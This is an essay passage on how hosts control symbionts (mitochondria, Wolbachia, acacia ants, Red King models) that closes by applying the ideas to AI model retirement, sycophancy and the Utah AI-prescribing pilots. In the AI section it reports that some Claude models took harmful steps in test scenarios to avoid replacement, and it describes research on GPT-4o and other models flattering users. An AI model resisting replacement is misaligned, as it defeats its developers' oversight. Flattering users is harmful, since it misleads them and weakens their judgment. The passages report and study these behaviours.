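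Protein import let the host supply proteins the mitochondrion no longer made. The cell makes these proteins outside the mitochondrion, many of them with a tag of 10 to 100 amino acids that directs them there. Protein complexes in the mitochondrion's two membranes recognize the tag and thread the protein through, and an enzyme then usually cuts the tag off. Much of this machinery evolved from the bacterium's own systems for exporting proteins and inserting them into membranes. It seems to have evolved early, since Kay and colleagues date two duplications of import genes to around 2.1 billion years ago.

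A typical mitochondrion contains about 1,000 kinds of protein. In animals, it makes 13 of them from its own genes, and nuclear genes encode the other 99% or so. Only 10 to 20% of the proteins clearly trace back to alphaproteobacteria, although others may have changed too much to recognize. The host therefore took over the bacterium's old genes and also added proteins that the bacterium never had, and so gained control over how a mitochondrion grows and maintains itself.

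Protein import may also have worked as a ratchet. Sloan and colleagues suggest that some host proteins entered mitochondria by accident and happened to do the same job as a protein encoded by a mitochondrial gene. If the mitochondrion then lost that gene, it came to depend on the imported protein.

Carrier proteins gave the host access to the bacterium's energy. A free-living bacterium gains nothing by releasing ATP, which it needs for its own growth. A carrier in the mitochondrion's inner membrane exports ATP in exchange for ADP, which the mitochondrion converts back into ATP. The gene for this carrier is in the nucleus, and biologists have often proposed that this carrier was the first one the host inserted. If the bacterium began as a parasite that imported ATP, the flow must have reversed.

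The host controls the number of mitochondria by controlling their division. Alphaproteobacteria divide by tightening an internal ring of a protein called FtsZ. In the ancestral eukaryote, mitochondria still used FtsZ, but they also had an outer ring of host-made protein. Animals, fungi and plants have since lost the bacterial system in their mitochondria and rely on the outer ring. In eukaryotes that kept FtsZ, its gene is now in the nucleus. The cell can therefore adjust mitochondrial division to its own growth and division. It has looser control over mitochondrial DNA, because most cells do not copy each DNA molecule exactly once per cell division.

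### Inheritance through one parent

In most animals and plants, offspring inherit mitochondria only from their mother. A human egg contains over 100,000 copies of mitochondrial DNA, while a sperm carries few, and the embryo normally destroys those few or fails to copy them. But yeast inherits mitochondria from both parents, and in some mussels, males pass their mitochondria to their sons.

Inheritance through one parent keeps the mitochondria in a cell closely related. If both parents contributed, two unrelated lineages would compete in every embryo, and the one that copied itself faster could spread even if it was worse at making ATP. In many animals, each egg's mitochondrial DNA also comes from only a small sample of the mother's. This makes the copies within one offspring more alike and increases the differences between offspring, so selection can act on whole organisms.

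Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, show how strongly mixing can favour selfish symbionts. In their model, each of *N* hosts contains *K* symbionts, and a selfish variant has a reproductive advantage *β* over a cooperative one in the same host. In each generation, a host receives a symbiont from outside with probability *m*. In the simplest case, symbionts do not affect their hosts' survival and mutation favours neither variant. The long-run share of cooperative variants is then

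*p* = 1/(1 + exp[2*β*(*K* + 2*Nm*)]).

With 1,000 hosts, 100 symbionts per host and *β* = 0.001, the cooperative share is about 45% if symbionts pass only from parent to offspring (vertical transmission). The share falls to 1.5% if every host also receives one outside symbiont per generation. Mixing makes the symbionts behave more like one large population, in which the slower-reproducing variant is less likely to persist by chance.

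Selection between hosts instead favors the cooperative variant. Suppose this variant increases its host's reproductive success by *α*. By a rough extension of the formula for vertical transmission, cooperation then prevails when *Nα* exceeds *Kβ*. With 1,000 symbionts per host and *α* = *β*, cooperation prevails only if there are more than 1,000 hosts. If the selfish variant's advantage, *β*, is 100 times the host's benefit, the threshold rises to 100,000 hosts.

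Lynch and colleagues conclude that symbionts usually evolve to exploit their hosts and that hosts can "enslave" them only under narrow conditions. Vertical transmission and a small founding sample help mitochondria meet those conditions, even though a cell may contain thousands of copies of mitochondrial DNA.

### Control without choosing partners

A pea plant has to compare its nodules because each houses bacteria that can live and reproduce elsewhere. A mitochondrion cannot live outside its host or reproduce without host proteins, so the host does not need a steady supply of better partners from the soil or the sea.

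In the model by Archetti and colleagues, the host keeps only 0.2 when the symbiont can earn 0.8 by living alone, but keeps 1 when the symbiont would earn nothing alone.

In Sharp and Foster's model, symbionts evolved ways around the host's control. Moving genes to the nucleus also makes this harder, because a mitochondrion has few genes left to evolve.

### Removing damaged mitochondria

Cells destroy poorly functioning mitochondria, which is the closest they come to a sanction. The best-understood pathway in animals uses protein import as a test. The cell continually makes a protein called PINK1, which a healthy mitochondrion imports and breaks down. Import requires a voltage across the inner membrane, which the mitochondrion maintains by respiring. If the voltage collapses, PINK1 builds up on the surface and activates another protein, Parkin. Together they mark the mitochondrion, and the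 cell wraps it in a membrane and digests it. In people, inherited faults in either protein can cause early-onset Parkinson's disease.

Like a sanction, the response harms the poor performer and spares its neighbours in the same cell. But the damage that triggers it may come from worn-out proteins rather than a harmful mutation. Destroying a mitochondrion with sound DNA keeps the cell healthy without selecting for better mitochondria.

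Mitochondria also regularly fuse and share their proteins, so one with defective DNA can maintain its voltage using proteins from the others. Mixed pea nodules protect non-fixing bacteria in a similar way. Removing damaged mitochondria still seems to restrain some mutants. When researchers disabled Parkin in roundworms with a defective mitochondrial genome, the proportion of defective copies rose.

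### Conflicts that remain

Biologists have two main explanations for why mitochondria have kept some genes. Local genes may let each mitochondrion adjust its respiration quickly, or some of the proteins may be too hard to deliver to the mitochondrion. When researchers expressed 12 of the respiratory proteins from the nucleus of human cells, the cells sent them to the wrong compartment. Whatever the reason, as long as mitochondria have their own DNA, variants of it can compete.

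Some mitochondrial genomes spread even though they harm the cell. In yeast, certain mitochondrial genomes have lost the genes for respiration but carry many copies of the sequences where DNA copying starts. When yeast with such a genome mates with normal yeast, more than 95% of the offspring may be unable to respire. These offspring can survive by fermenting sugar, but they grow slowly.

In the roundworms, the defective genome is missing about a fifth of the normal DNA, including four protein genes. It often makes up more than half the copies in a worm and persists for many generations, even though worms that carry it have fewer offspring. One explanation is that the worm responds to a shortage of working copies by making more mitochondrial DNA, including more of the defective kind.

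Inheritance through one parent creates a further conflict in plants. Most flowering plants produce both pollen and seeds, but their mitochondria usually pass only through the seeds. A mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making pollen, a condition called cytoplasmic male sterility, can therefore spread if the plant uses the saved resources to make more seeds.

Male sterility can benefit a plant's mitochondrial genes while harming its nuclear genes. Suppose a normal plant makes 100 seeds and its pollen fathers 100 more, while a male-sterile plant makes 110 seeds and fathers none. If the plant is male-sterile, 110 offspring inherit its mitochondria instead of 100. A nuclear gene has a half chance of entering each offspring, whether through seed or pollen, so its expected number of copies falls from 100 to 55.

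Natural selection on the nucleus therefore favours genes that restore pollen production. Many of these restorer genes encode proteins that the mitochondrion imports and that block or destroy the RNA made from the sterility gene. The host's control over imports lets it suppress a selfish gene without removing it. Male sterility can reappear if the restorer is lost, for example when two plant populations cross.

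### Energy did not bring control

Respiration may well have been the bacterium's most valuable ability. Fermenting a molecule of glucose yields about 2 molecules of ATP, while respiring it fully with oxygen yields around 30. The bacterium nevertheless became the subordinate partner, because the host gained control of its growth and division. The ATP it produced gave the host a reason to keep it, but did not protect it once the host could draw that ATP off.

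The difference in ability between the host and the bacterium may have been smaller than the standard account suggests. The University of Texas at Austin's *New study published in Nature on an expansion of genomic catalog* reports that some of the host's closest living relatives have genes for respiring oxygen. The ancestor they share with eukaryotes may already have respired oxygen.

Biologists also disagree about how much the extra energy mattered. Some think complex cells could not have evolved without it. *Endosymbiosis* disputes this, noting that eukaryotes grow no faster than bacteria of similar size and that some eukaryotes with greatly reduced mitochondria still have complex cells. *ATP requirements for growth* argues that the calculations behind this scepticism misstate how much energy growth requires. The dates from Kay and colleagues suggest that much of the host's complexity evolved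 before the mitochondrion, though the extra energy could still have helped later complexity evolve.

### Domesticated, exploited or mutually dependent?

Biologists often say that the host domesticated the bacterium. *In the beginning was the word* (Oborník, 2019) compares this to the domestication of farm animals, which people first hunted and later kept. People and livestock came to depend on each other, and both became far more numerous. But Oborník points out that the bacterium might equally have invaded and colonized the host, in which case human bodies could be seen as elaborate incubators for bacteria. At a low estimate of 100 mitochondria per cell, one person carries about 3,000 trillion.

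Control of reproduction is a better test of who domesticated whom than numbers are, since domesticated species such as wheat and chickens are also very numerous. By that test, the host domesticated the mitochondrion, because the host provides the machinery that divides it and largely determines which copies reach the next generation. Mitochondria that cause male sterility in plants are a partial exception, because they alter how the host reproduces.

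The comparison with farm animals fails in other ways. A farmer can choose a bull before breeding from it, but a cell can't plan and inherits nearly all its mitochondria from one parent. Domesticated animals also keep almost all their genes, and some, such as pigs and goats, can live as feral populations, whereas mitochondria have lost most of their genes and can't live independently.

Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon took a harsher view in 2017, arguing that when one organism lives inside another, the relationship is often better understood as exploitation than as mutual benefit. Keeling had helped study *Euplotes*, a single-celled host that needs *Polynucleobacter* bacteria to survive. The University of British Columbia reported that the bacteria gain no advantage from the relationship. The hosts repeatedly take them up from the water and later replace them with fresh ones.

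The mitochondrion's case is less clear, because its host cannot usually replace it and came to depend on it too. *Endosymbiosis* describes how the host stopped making ATP at its own outer membrane and lost its own system for assembling iron–sulphur clusters. These small groups of atoms are essential parts of many proteins, including some that copy and repair the host's DNA. Each partner lost functions that the other could provide, which could have left them unable to separate even if the relationship made one or both worse off than before.

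Exploitation is also hard to define once the partners reproduce together. A cell and its mitochondria now largely form one evolutionary individual, a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole. A mitochondrion that harms the cell usually harms its own descendants. The exceptions are mainly cases where the genes it still has can spread despite harming the cell, as in yeast and male-sterile plants.

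Eukaryotes and their mitochondria depend on each other, but not quite equally. *Monocercomonoides exilis*, a single-celled eukaryote that lives in the guts of chinchillas, has lost its mitochondria entirely. It makes ATP without oxygen and assembles iron–sulphur clusters with a system that its ancestors acquired from other bacteria. Biologists know of no mitochondrion that has gone back to living on its own, and none plausibly could, because mitochondria retain at most 66 protein genes.

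## Wolbachia and fast-evolving symbionts: when the host is not in control

*Wolbachia* bacteria live inside the cells of many insects and other arthropods, and of some nematode worms. They pass from mother to offspring in the egg, as mitochondria do, but they still have the genes for their own division, which mitochondria have lost. Many strains also change how their hosts reproduce.

Sperm do not carry *Wolbachia*, so male hosts cannot pass the bacteria to their offspring. According to *The spread of incompatibility-inducing parasites in sub-divided host populations*, the infection spreads if an infected female has more infected daughters than the average female has daughters. The bacteria can do this by helping infected females, turning sons into daughters, or hindering uninfected females. Mitochondrial genes that make plants male-sterile spread for much the same reason.

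### How a harmful infection spreads

The manipulation biologists have documented most often is cytoplasmic incompatibility. The bacteria alter the sperm of infected males so that an uninfected egg fertilized by that sperm usually dies early in development. Infected eggs contain a second bacterial factor that rescues the embryo. An infected female can therefore breed with any male, while an uninfected female loses eggs whenever she mates with an infected male.

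In an example with invented numbers, a population has 100 males and 100 females, and 20 of each are infected. They mate at random, each female lays 10 eggs, and every incompatible egg dies. The 20 infected females have 200 offspring, all infected. The 80 uninfected females lay 800 eggs but lose a fifth, leaving 640. The infected share rises from 20% to 200/840, or about 24%. As infected males become more common, uninfected females lose more eggs and the infection spreads faster. The infected share reaches 48% after four generations and 97% after seven.

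The infection can spread even if it harms the females that carry it. If infected females lay only 8 eggs, they still do better than uninfected females once more than 20% of males are infected. Below that threshold the infection declines, from 10% to 9% in one generation for example, while above it the infection grows, as from 30% to 33%. *The spread of Wolbachia through mosquito populations* describes such a threshold for a strain that reduces the fertility of *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads dengue. Public-health projects that release infected mosquitoes to block the virus have to release enough to push the infection above the threshold.

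Once every host is infected, all matings are compatible, but every female lays 8 eggs instead of 10 and the population has gained nothing in return. The infection has also removed each female's outside option, because nearly all her eggs would die if she got rid of the bacteria.

A new strain starts out rare, when incompatibility hardly helps it. *Stochastic Fluctuations of the Facultative Endosymbiont Wolbachia due to Finite Host Population* gives the condition for a rare strain to spread as *F*(1 − *μ*) > 1, where *F* is the fertility of infected females relative to uninfected ones and *μ* is the share of their eggs that escape infection. If 5% of eggs escape, infected females need at least 5.3% more offspring than uninfected ones. A strain must therefore help its hosts at first or, in a small population, become common enough by chance for incompatibility to spread it.

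Biologists have rarely seen *Wolbachia* spread in the wild. The best-known case is in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* in California, and *Rapid Sequential Spread of Two Wolbachia Variants in Drosophila simulans* describes two more spreads in the same species.

Lynch and colleagues find it difficult to see how a symbiont could enslave its host, because selection among hosts ultimately determines which symbionts survive. Cytoplasmic incompatibility suggests one way, since the bacteria that cause it change which hosts leave descendants. Lynch and colleagues do not include this effect in their model.

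### Resistance and dependence

Incompatibility gives hosts little opportunity to evolve defences. *Why Antagonistic Traits against Cytoplasmic Incompatibility Are So Elusive* points out that incompatibility puts only infected males and uninfected females under selection. If a share *p* of the population is infected and mating is random, *p*(1 − *p*) of matings are incompatible. That is never more than a quarter, and it falls to about 1% when 99% are infected, so the pressure to evolve a defence fades as the infection becomes nearly universal.

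*Alternative evolutionary outcomes following endosymbiont‐mediated selection on male mating preference alleles* models how males could also evolve to avoid incompatible mates.

Strains that kill male embryos put their hosts under much stronger pressure. Dead males leave more food for their infected sisters, and sometimes the sisters eat them. But when there is only one male to every 99 females, the average male has 99 times as many offspring as the average female, so a host gene that keeps sons alive spreads very quickly. In Samoa, males of the butterfly *Hypolimnas bolina* rose from about 1% of the population in 2001 to around 40% five years later, after a gene that suppresses male-killing had spread. The butterflies still carried the bacteria, and the surviving males caused cytoplasmic incompatibility.

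*Wolbachia* depend on infected females to reproduce, so selection also favours strains that benefit those females. *Wolbachia-Virus interactions and arbovirus control through population replacement in mosquitoes* lists strains that supply nutrients, increase egg production or protect against pathogens, and notes that one infection can combine parasitism with mutualism. In California, infected *D. simulans* females laid fewer eggs than uninfected ones in the 1980s, but about 10% more roughly two decades later. A strain can therefore spread at first by harming uninfected females and later come to benefit infected ones.

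Some hosts can no longer live normally without *Wolbachia*. Females of the parasitic wasp *Asobara tabida* produce no mature eggs if antibiotics remove the bacteria. The worms that cause river blindness also depend on the bacteria, so doctors can sterilize the worms by giving patients an antibiotic. The worms' dependence may reflect a real benefit, but the wasp's looks more like what Sullivan calls addiction, because related wasps make eggs without the bacteria.

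### Acacias and the ants that cannot leave

Hosts can create dependence as well. The *Pseudomyrmex* ants of bullhorn acacias live on the trees' nearly sucrose-free nectar. Their larvae still have invertase, the enzyme that breaks down sucrose, although biologists had assumed that the ants lost the ability to digest sucrose through evolution.

The ecologist Martin Heil and his colleagues report in *Partner manipulation stabilises a horizontally transmitted mutualism* that the tree disables the ants' invertase. Chitinase, one of the main proteins in the nectar, inhibited invertase from the ants' guts. It worked quickly even in gut fluid without cells, so the two enzymes probably interact directly. According to *National Geographic* (2013), a worker takes her first sip of nectar soon after becoming an adult, which disables her invertase for good. When the team varied the first meal, young workers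 that started on sucrose syrup could digest it, while those that started on acacia nectar later refused sugar water (*Dictionnaire amoureux des fourmis*, 2013).

Mitochondria became dependent on their hosts by losing genes over millions of years, but an acacia makes each new worker ant dependent on it with a single meal. The ant's food supply then depends on the tree's health, which strengthens partner-fidelity feedback.

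This tie does not keep out ants that never defended the tree. In *How to Prevent Cheating*, Kautz, Lumbsch and colleagues (2009) found no mutualists that had turned into cheats, and found that ants that exploit acacias did not descend from mutualists. They concluded that digestive specialization can stop a partner from becoming a cheat, but that the trees need some other protection against parasites.

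Generous feeding may let a host screen its partners. Grasso, Pandolfi and colleagues (2015), in *Extrafloral-nectar-based partner manipulation in plant–ant relationships*, describe how abundant nectar makes defending ants more active and aggressive, so they win the competition for the tree. The tree doesn't need to recognize defenders or parasites. Defenders occupied more than 90% of the acacias that offered high rewards, whereas parasitic ants occupied about half of those that offered low rewards.

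### Arms races favour speed

A tree can keep its ant colony even though only the ants can move. A similar puzzle arises when partners evolve at different speeds. Bacteria divide many times during an insect's life, so one would expect them to adapt first and control the partnership.

In a pure conflict, the side that evolves faster is usually ahead. A parasite might have two possible surface coats, for example, while its host population can recognize only one at a time. The host does well when it recognizes the parasite's current coat, and the parasite does well otherwise. Whichever side is losing is under pressure to change, so the two populations keep evolving in response to each other indefinitely. If a new coat takes over in 10 days and the host needs 80 days to catch up, the parasite is ahead for 80 days out of every 90.

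Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) modelled this kind of conflict in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*. In the long run, the faster-evolving population did better, whether its speed came from shorter generations, more mutations, a larger population or stronger selection.

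### The Red King effect

In a mutualism, both sides lose if they fail to reach an arrangement. Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann argued in 2003 that this can favour the slower-evolving side, which they called the Red King effect. The University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002) describes one of their examples, ants and the caterpillars of lycaenid butterflies. The ants protect the caterpillars from parasites, and the caterpillars feed the ants a sugary secretion. Each would benefit more if the other gave more.

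The model reduces this to two strategies, generous and selfish. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) restates it with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. One generous partner is enough to produce the benefit for both, and two generous partners share the cost. The table gives the slow partner's payoff first.

| | Fast partner generous | Fast partner selfish |
|---|---|---|
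| Slow partner generous | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 2 |
| Slow partner selfish | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Evolution reaches a stable state when one species is entirely selfish and the other entirely generous. The generous species gets the smaller share, but any member that turned selfish would get nothing.

Which species ends up generous depends on how fast each evolves and on the share of generous individuals each starts with. If a share *g* of the other species is generous, a selfish individual gets 2*g* on average and a generous one gets 1.5*g* + (1 − *g*), so the selfish individual does better only when *g* is above two-thirds.

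Suppose that half of each species starts out generous and that one species evolves eight times as fast as the other. At first, a selfish individual in either species gets an average payoff of 1 and a generous one gets 1.25, so generosity spreads in both. When the fast species becomes more than two-thirds generous, the slow one has only reached about 51%. From then on, selfish individuals in the slow species do better than generous ones, so generosity there declines. It has fallen to about 44% by the time the fast species is 96% generous, and it continues to fall to zero, leaving the slow species with a payoff of 2 and the fast one with 1.

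If both species instead start out 80% generous, selection favors selfishness in both. The fast species becomes selfish first and takes the larger share. If the fast species adapts almost instantly, the outcome depends only on the slow species' starting point, and the slow species takes the larger share whenever it starts out less than two-thirds generous.

The Max Planck Society's *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (2003) explains why starting points may further favour the slow species. Each species grows best where it is selfish and its partner is generous, so most individuals of both species may come from places where their own species is selfish. When the two meet, the fast species becomes generous first.

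Bergstrom and Lachmann compare a slowly evolving species to a negotiator whose hands are tied, who can sometimes get a better deal because the other side has to make the concessions. However, the advantage goes to the species as a whole. Bergstrom did not expect natural selection to favour slow evolution, and a mutant that adapts faster than its neighbours would not slow its species down.

*The Evolution of Extortion* (2012) examines strategies in repeated games that secure a fixed advantage over the other player. It reaches a related result, finding that in contests between two populations these strategies benefit the one that evolves more slowly.

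### When slowness stops helping

The Red King effect depends on how well two generous partners do together. Veller and colleagues call this payoff *k*, which is 1.5 in the table. Selfishness has the higher payoff when the generous share of the other species is above 1/(3 − *k*). If *k* falls to 0.5, perhaps because the partners duplicate each other's work, the threshold drops from two-thirds to 40%. Selection then favors selfishness in both species from more starting points, and the fast species becomes selfish first. The slow species has the advantage only if *k* is above 1.

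The number of partners matters in the same way. Gokhale and Traulsen kept the benefit and cost unchanged but let each individual interact with 19 members of the other species instead of one. With that many partners, at least one is likely to be generous, so an individual does better by being selfish once just 6.3% of the other species is generous. From most starting points, the species that evolved eight times as fast now took the larger share.

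In nature, hosts and symbionts often have unequal numbers of partners. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, found that a slow-evolving host can gain the advantage when it deals with many symbionts that each have only one host. When both sides have many partners, as plants and root fungi do, the fast-evolving symbionts gain the advantage. Extra rewards for cooperation can return it to the host.

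These models assume very large populations, in which evolution stops once it reaches one of the two stable arrangements. In small populations, chance occasionally moves a species from one to the other. Veller and colleagues found that this can reverse Bergstrom and Lachmann's result. With *k* = 1.5, slower evolution helped in the short run but hurt in the long run if it came from weaker selection or a smaller population. Differences in generation time and mutation rate had almost no long-run effect. In their small populations, the long run began after roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations. In large populations under strong selection, it would begin far too late to matter, and Bergstrom and Lachmann's result would stand.

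### Hosts that move first

In Bergstrom and Lachmann's model, every member of one species meets every member of the other. But a host usually has its own symbionts, which may adapt to it during its lifetime. *A Slowly Evolving Host Moves First in Symbiotic Interactions* (Damore and Gore, 2011) showed that if the symbionts evolve much faster than the host, the outcome is the same as in a game where the host moves first and the symbionts respond.

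Moving first helps the host in a mutualism. With the payoffs in the table, a selfish host gets 2 because its symbionts evolve to be generous, while a generous host gets 1 because its symbionts evolve to be selfish. Selfish hosts therefore leave more descendants, whatever the starting point. In an arms race, moving first hurts the host, because the parasites adapt to whichever defence it has.

Neither model includes the constant incentive to cheat found in most of the cases so far. In the table, a partner facing a selfish one does best by being generous, whereas a rhizobium would always save energy by fixing less nitrogen if nothing else changed. Frean and Abraham (2004) modelled this harder case in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*. Each unit of help lowers the giver's payoff by *c* and raises the receiver's by *b*, and the host can adjust its help to what a symbiont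 gives. A symbiont does best by giving as much as it can if the host returns more than *c*/*b* units for each unit received.

A host that returns barely more than this does best. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 4, it returns just over a quarter of a unit for each unit it receives. The symbiont gives up 1 and gets back little more than 1, while the host gains about 3.75. In simulations with 100 hosts, each carrying 25 symbionts, these "misers" took over, and the average symbiont gained less than a tenth as much as the average host.

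The result depends on the host responding to each symbiont separately. When Frean and Abraham let hosts respond only to the average contribution, both sides soon stopped cooperating. The symbionts in their model also couldn't leave, and a miserly host would have to give more to keep one that had an outside option.

Frean and Abraham offered their model to explain why symbionts seem to gain so little from their hosts. *Production possibility frontiers in phototroph:heterotroph symbioses* objects that they lumped together very different partnerships and treated changes in the symbionts' way of life as losses. Rhizobia fit the premise poorly, since far more of them usually leave a nodule than enter it.

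Lynch and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about fast evolution. In their model, faster turnover or mutation among the symbionts makes them more likely to evolve to exploit the host. The host may evolve to exploit them in return, which can end in a stalemate that leaves the host no better off than before. The conclusions differ because Lynch and colleagues assume that the host has the same effect on all the symbionts inside it. It therefore cannot favour the more generous ones, and fast evolution just gives selfish variants more chances to spread.

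A host might be able to favour generous symbionts without identifying them. Frean and Abraham suggest that it could flood its tissues with a substance toxic only to symbionts that fail to carry out a useful reaction. The bobtail squid may do something similar, if making light protects its bacteria from the oxidizing chemicals in the light organ. The sanction would act on each cell separately, however many there were and however quickly they divided, until a mutant arose that could survive the poison another way.

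## AI systems today: who chooses them and what punishes them

Symbionts multiply by dividing inside a host or passing into its eggs, while an AI model multiplies when people copy a file. For a chatbot, the file contains billions of numbers, called weights, which a company sets by training the model on text and on ratings of its answers. The company then copies the weights onto as many computers as it needs. The copies are identical, and using one normally doesn't change its weights, so all of them have the same faults.

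Developers control this copying most directly. They train and test many candidate versions, release a few, and later retire those. Customers affect how many copies a company runs, because a model that loses users needs fewer computers. Governments can bar a model from certain uses or fine the company behind it.

The nearest equivalent of reproductive success for an AI model is how many copies run, for how long, and how much of its behaviour developers carry over into later models. Developers may carry over much of a model's behaviour even if few copies of it ran, and only briefly.

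### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model it had released in 2024, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many paying customers objected, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). Some users had become attached to the model, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes as known for its people-pleasing style.

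GPT-4o's reprieve in ChatGPT lasted six months, but other companies' software can still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API).

| Date | What OpenAI did or plans to do |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers |
| February 13, 2026 | Removed it from ChatGPT again |
| April 3, 2026 | Removed it from the custom chatbots of business and education customers |
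| January 14, 2027 | Plans to remove it from the API |

When OpenAI (2026) announced the second removal, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates demand if it counts everyone who uses ChatGPT, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

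OpenAI also said that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters had shaped the personalities of the later models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that customers could now adjust a chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. The protest therefore did more to preserve GPT-4o's traits than to keep the model available. The retirement was closer to partner choice than to punishment, because OpenAI was moving its customers to models it preferred to run and did not present the decision as a response to anything GPT-4o had done wrong.

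Users could do little to stop it. They could cancel their subscriptions, but no rival could offer them GPT-4o, because only OpenAI could supply the weights. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some tried to make their own substitutes.

Businesses are in a similar position. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but gave three months for GPT-4o and no reason. Versions of GPT-4o that customers had trained further will stop working on the same day. The suggested replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per unit of text, but it reasons before answering by default, which can raise the total cost and break older software. Many websites also use a model that somebody chose in 2024 and never reviewed.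 Their owners aren't comparing models, so they may not switch to a better one until the old one shuts down.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model expressed about later models, though it did not promise to act on them. One of its reasons was that, in fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful steps to avoid being replaced.

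Retirement under this policy is more like dormancy than death. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 among the models due to retire in January 2027, little more than a year after its release. Customers will lose access, but Anthropic will keep the weights and could run the model again. This makes a mistaken retirement easier to undo than a plant's mistake, because a plant can't revive a good nodule it has starved.

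### Whether users choose well

Customers can improve AI models by their choices only if they can tell which models serve them well. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 975 participants. People chose game partners from mixed groups of humans and chatbots. The chatbots behaved more generously than the humans.

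When the researchers hid which partners were chatbots, participants did not favour the chatbots, and often attributed the chatbots' behaviour to humans and vice versa. When the researchers labelled the chatbots, participants avoided them at first, but came to choose them more than humans as they learned how each kind of partner behaved. Participants chose well once they knew which partners were chatbots and could see what they got in return.

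A chatbot's answers are harder to judge than a payment in a game. Developers ask people to rate answers, train software to predict the ratings, and then train the chatbot to earn high predicted ratings. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one, and so did the software that predicted their ratings. Training can therefore favour flattery, much as the hosts in Sharp and Foster's model ended up selecting for a trait that was no longer associated with help.

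In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, making more use of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off. It had released the update anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

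Flattery can also make people behave worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants who received flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated these answers higher and were more willing to use the chatbot again. Unlike a client fish, which feels a cleaner's bite at once, these participants enjoyed the answers that seem to have harmed them.

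The campaign to save GPT-4o shows that users liked the model, but it doesn't show whether the model served them well. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's argument that the campaign was itself evidence of a problem, because the model had pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement. This argument goes too far, because people would also campaign to keep a model that really helped them, and the users who wrote to OpenAI mentioned creative work as well as warmth. To find out whether the model served them well, researchers would have to measure something other than approval, as Cheng and colleagues did.

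### Probation in Utah

A government can ask for evidence of performance before it lets an AI system work alone. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

Physicians review the AI's prescriptions less closely as Utah's pilot progresses, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it is issued. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

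The state also limits the AI to treatments that people have approved in advance. The AI chooses among them using photographs of the patient's face and answers to set questions. It can't prescribe oral medicines or treat severe acne. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases.

Checking the prescriptions of the first 100 patients is enough to expose a common fault but not a rare one. Suppose each patient gets one prescription and physicians notice every mistake. If the AI makes a serious mistake in one prescription in 25, the chance of seeing none among 100 patients is less than 2%. If it makes one in 1,000, that chance is 90%, and it is still 55% after 600 patients. If physicians later review one prescription in ten, they will see such a rare mistake about once in every 10,000 prescriptions issued.

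That may be acceptable for an acne cream, where most mistakes do little damage. The stakes are higher in Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, including drugs for blood pressure and diabetes. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs and later sample about 10%. The state's medical board worried that the AI would act without enough clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians were still approving every renewal in the first phase.

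The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to send the state a monthly report that includes complaints and how often physicians agreed with the AI. If the company breaks its obligations, the state can demand a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the agreement ends and the company loses its exemption from the usual licensing rules. Either side can also end the agreement at any time without giving a reason.

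Much of the state's information therefore comes from the company it is supervising, although patients can complain to the state directly. Patients can also sue, but it is unclear who would pay. The health-law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not yet decided whether the company behind a prescribing AI is responsible as a doctor would be. The law professor Sara Gerke said of the Nolla pilot that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that the AI might count as a medical device that needs federal review.

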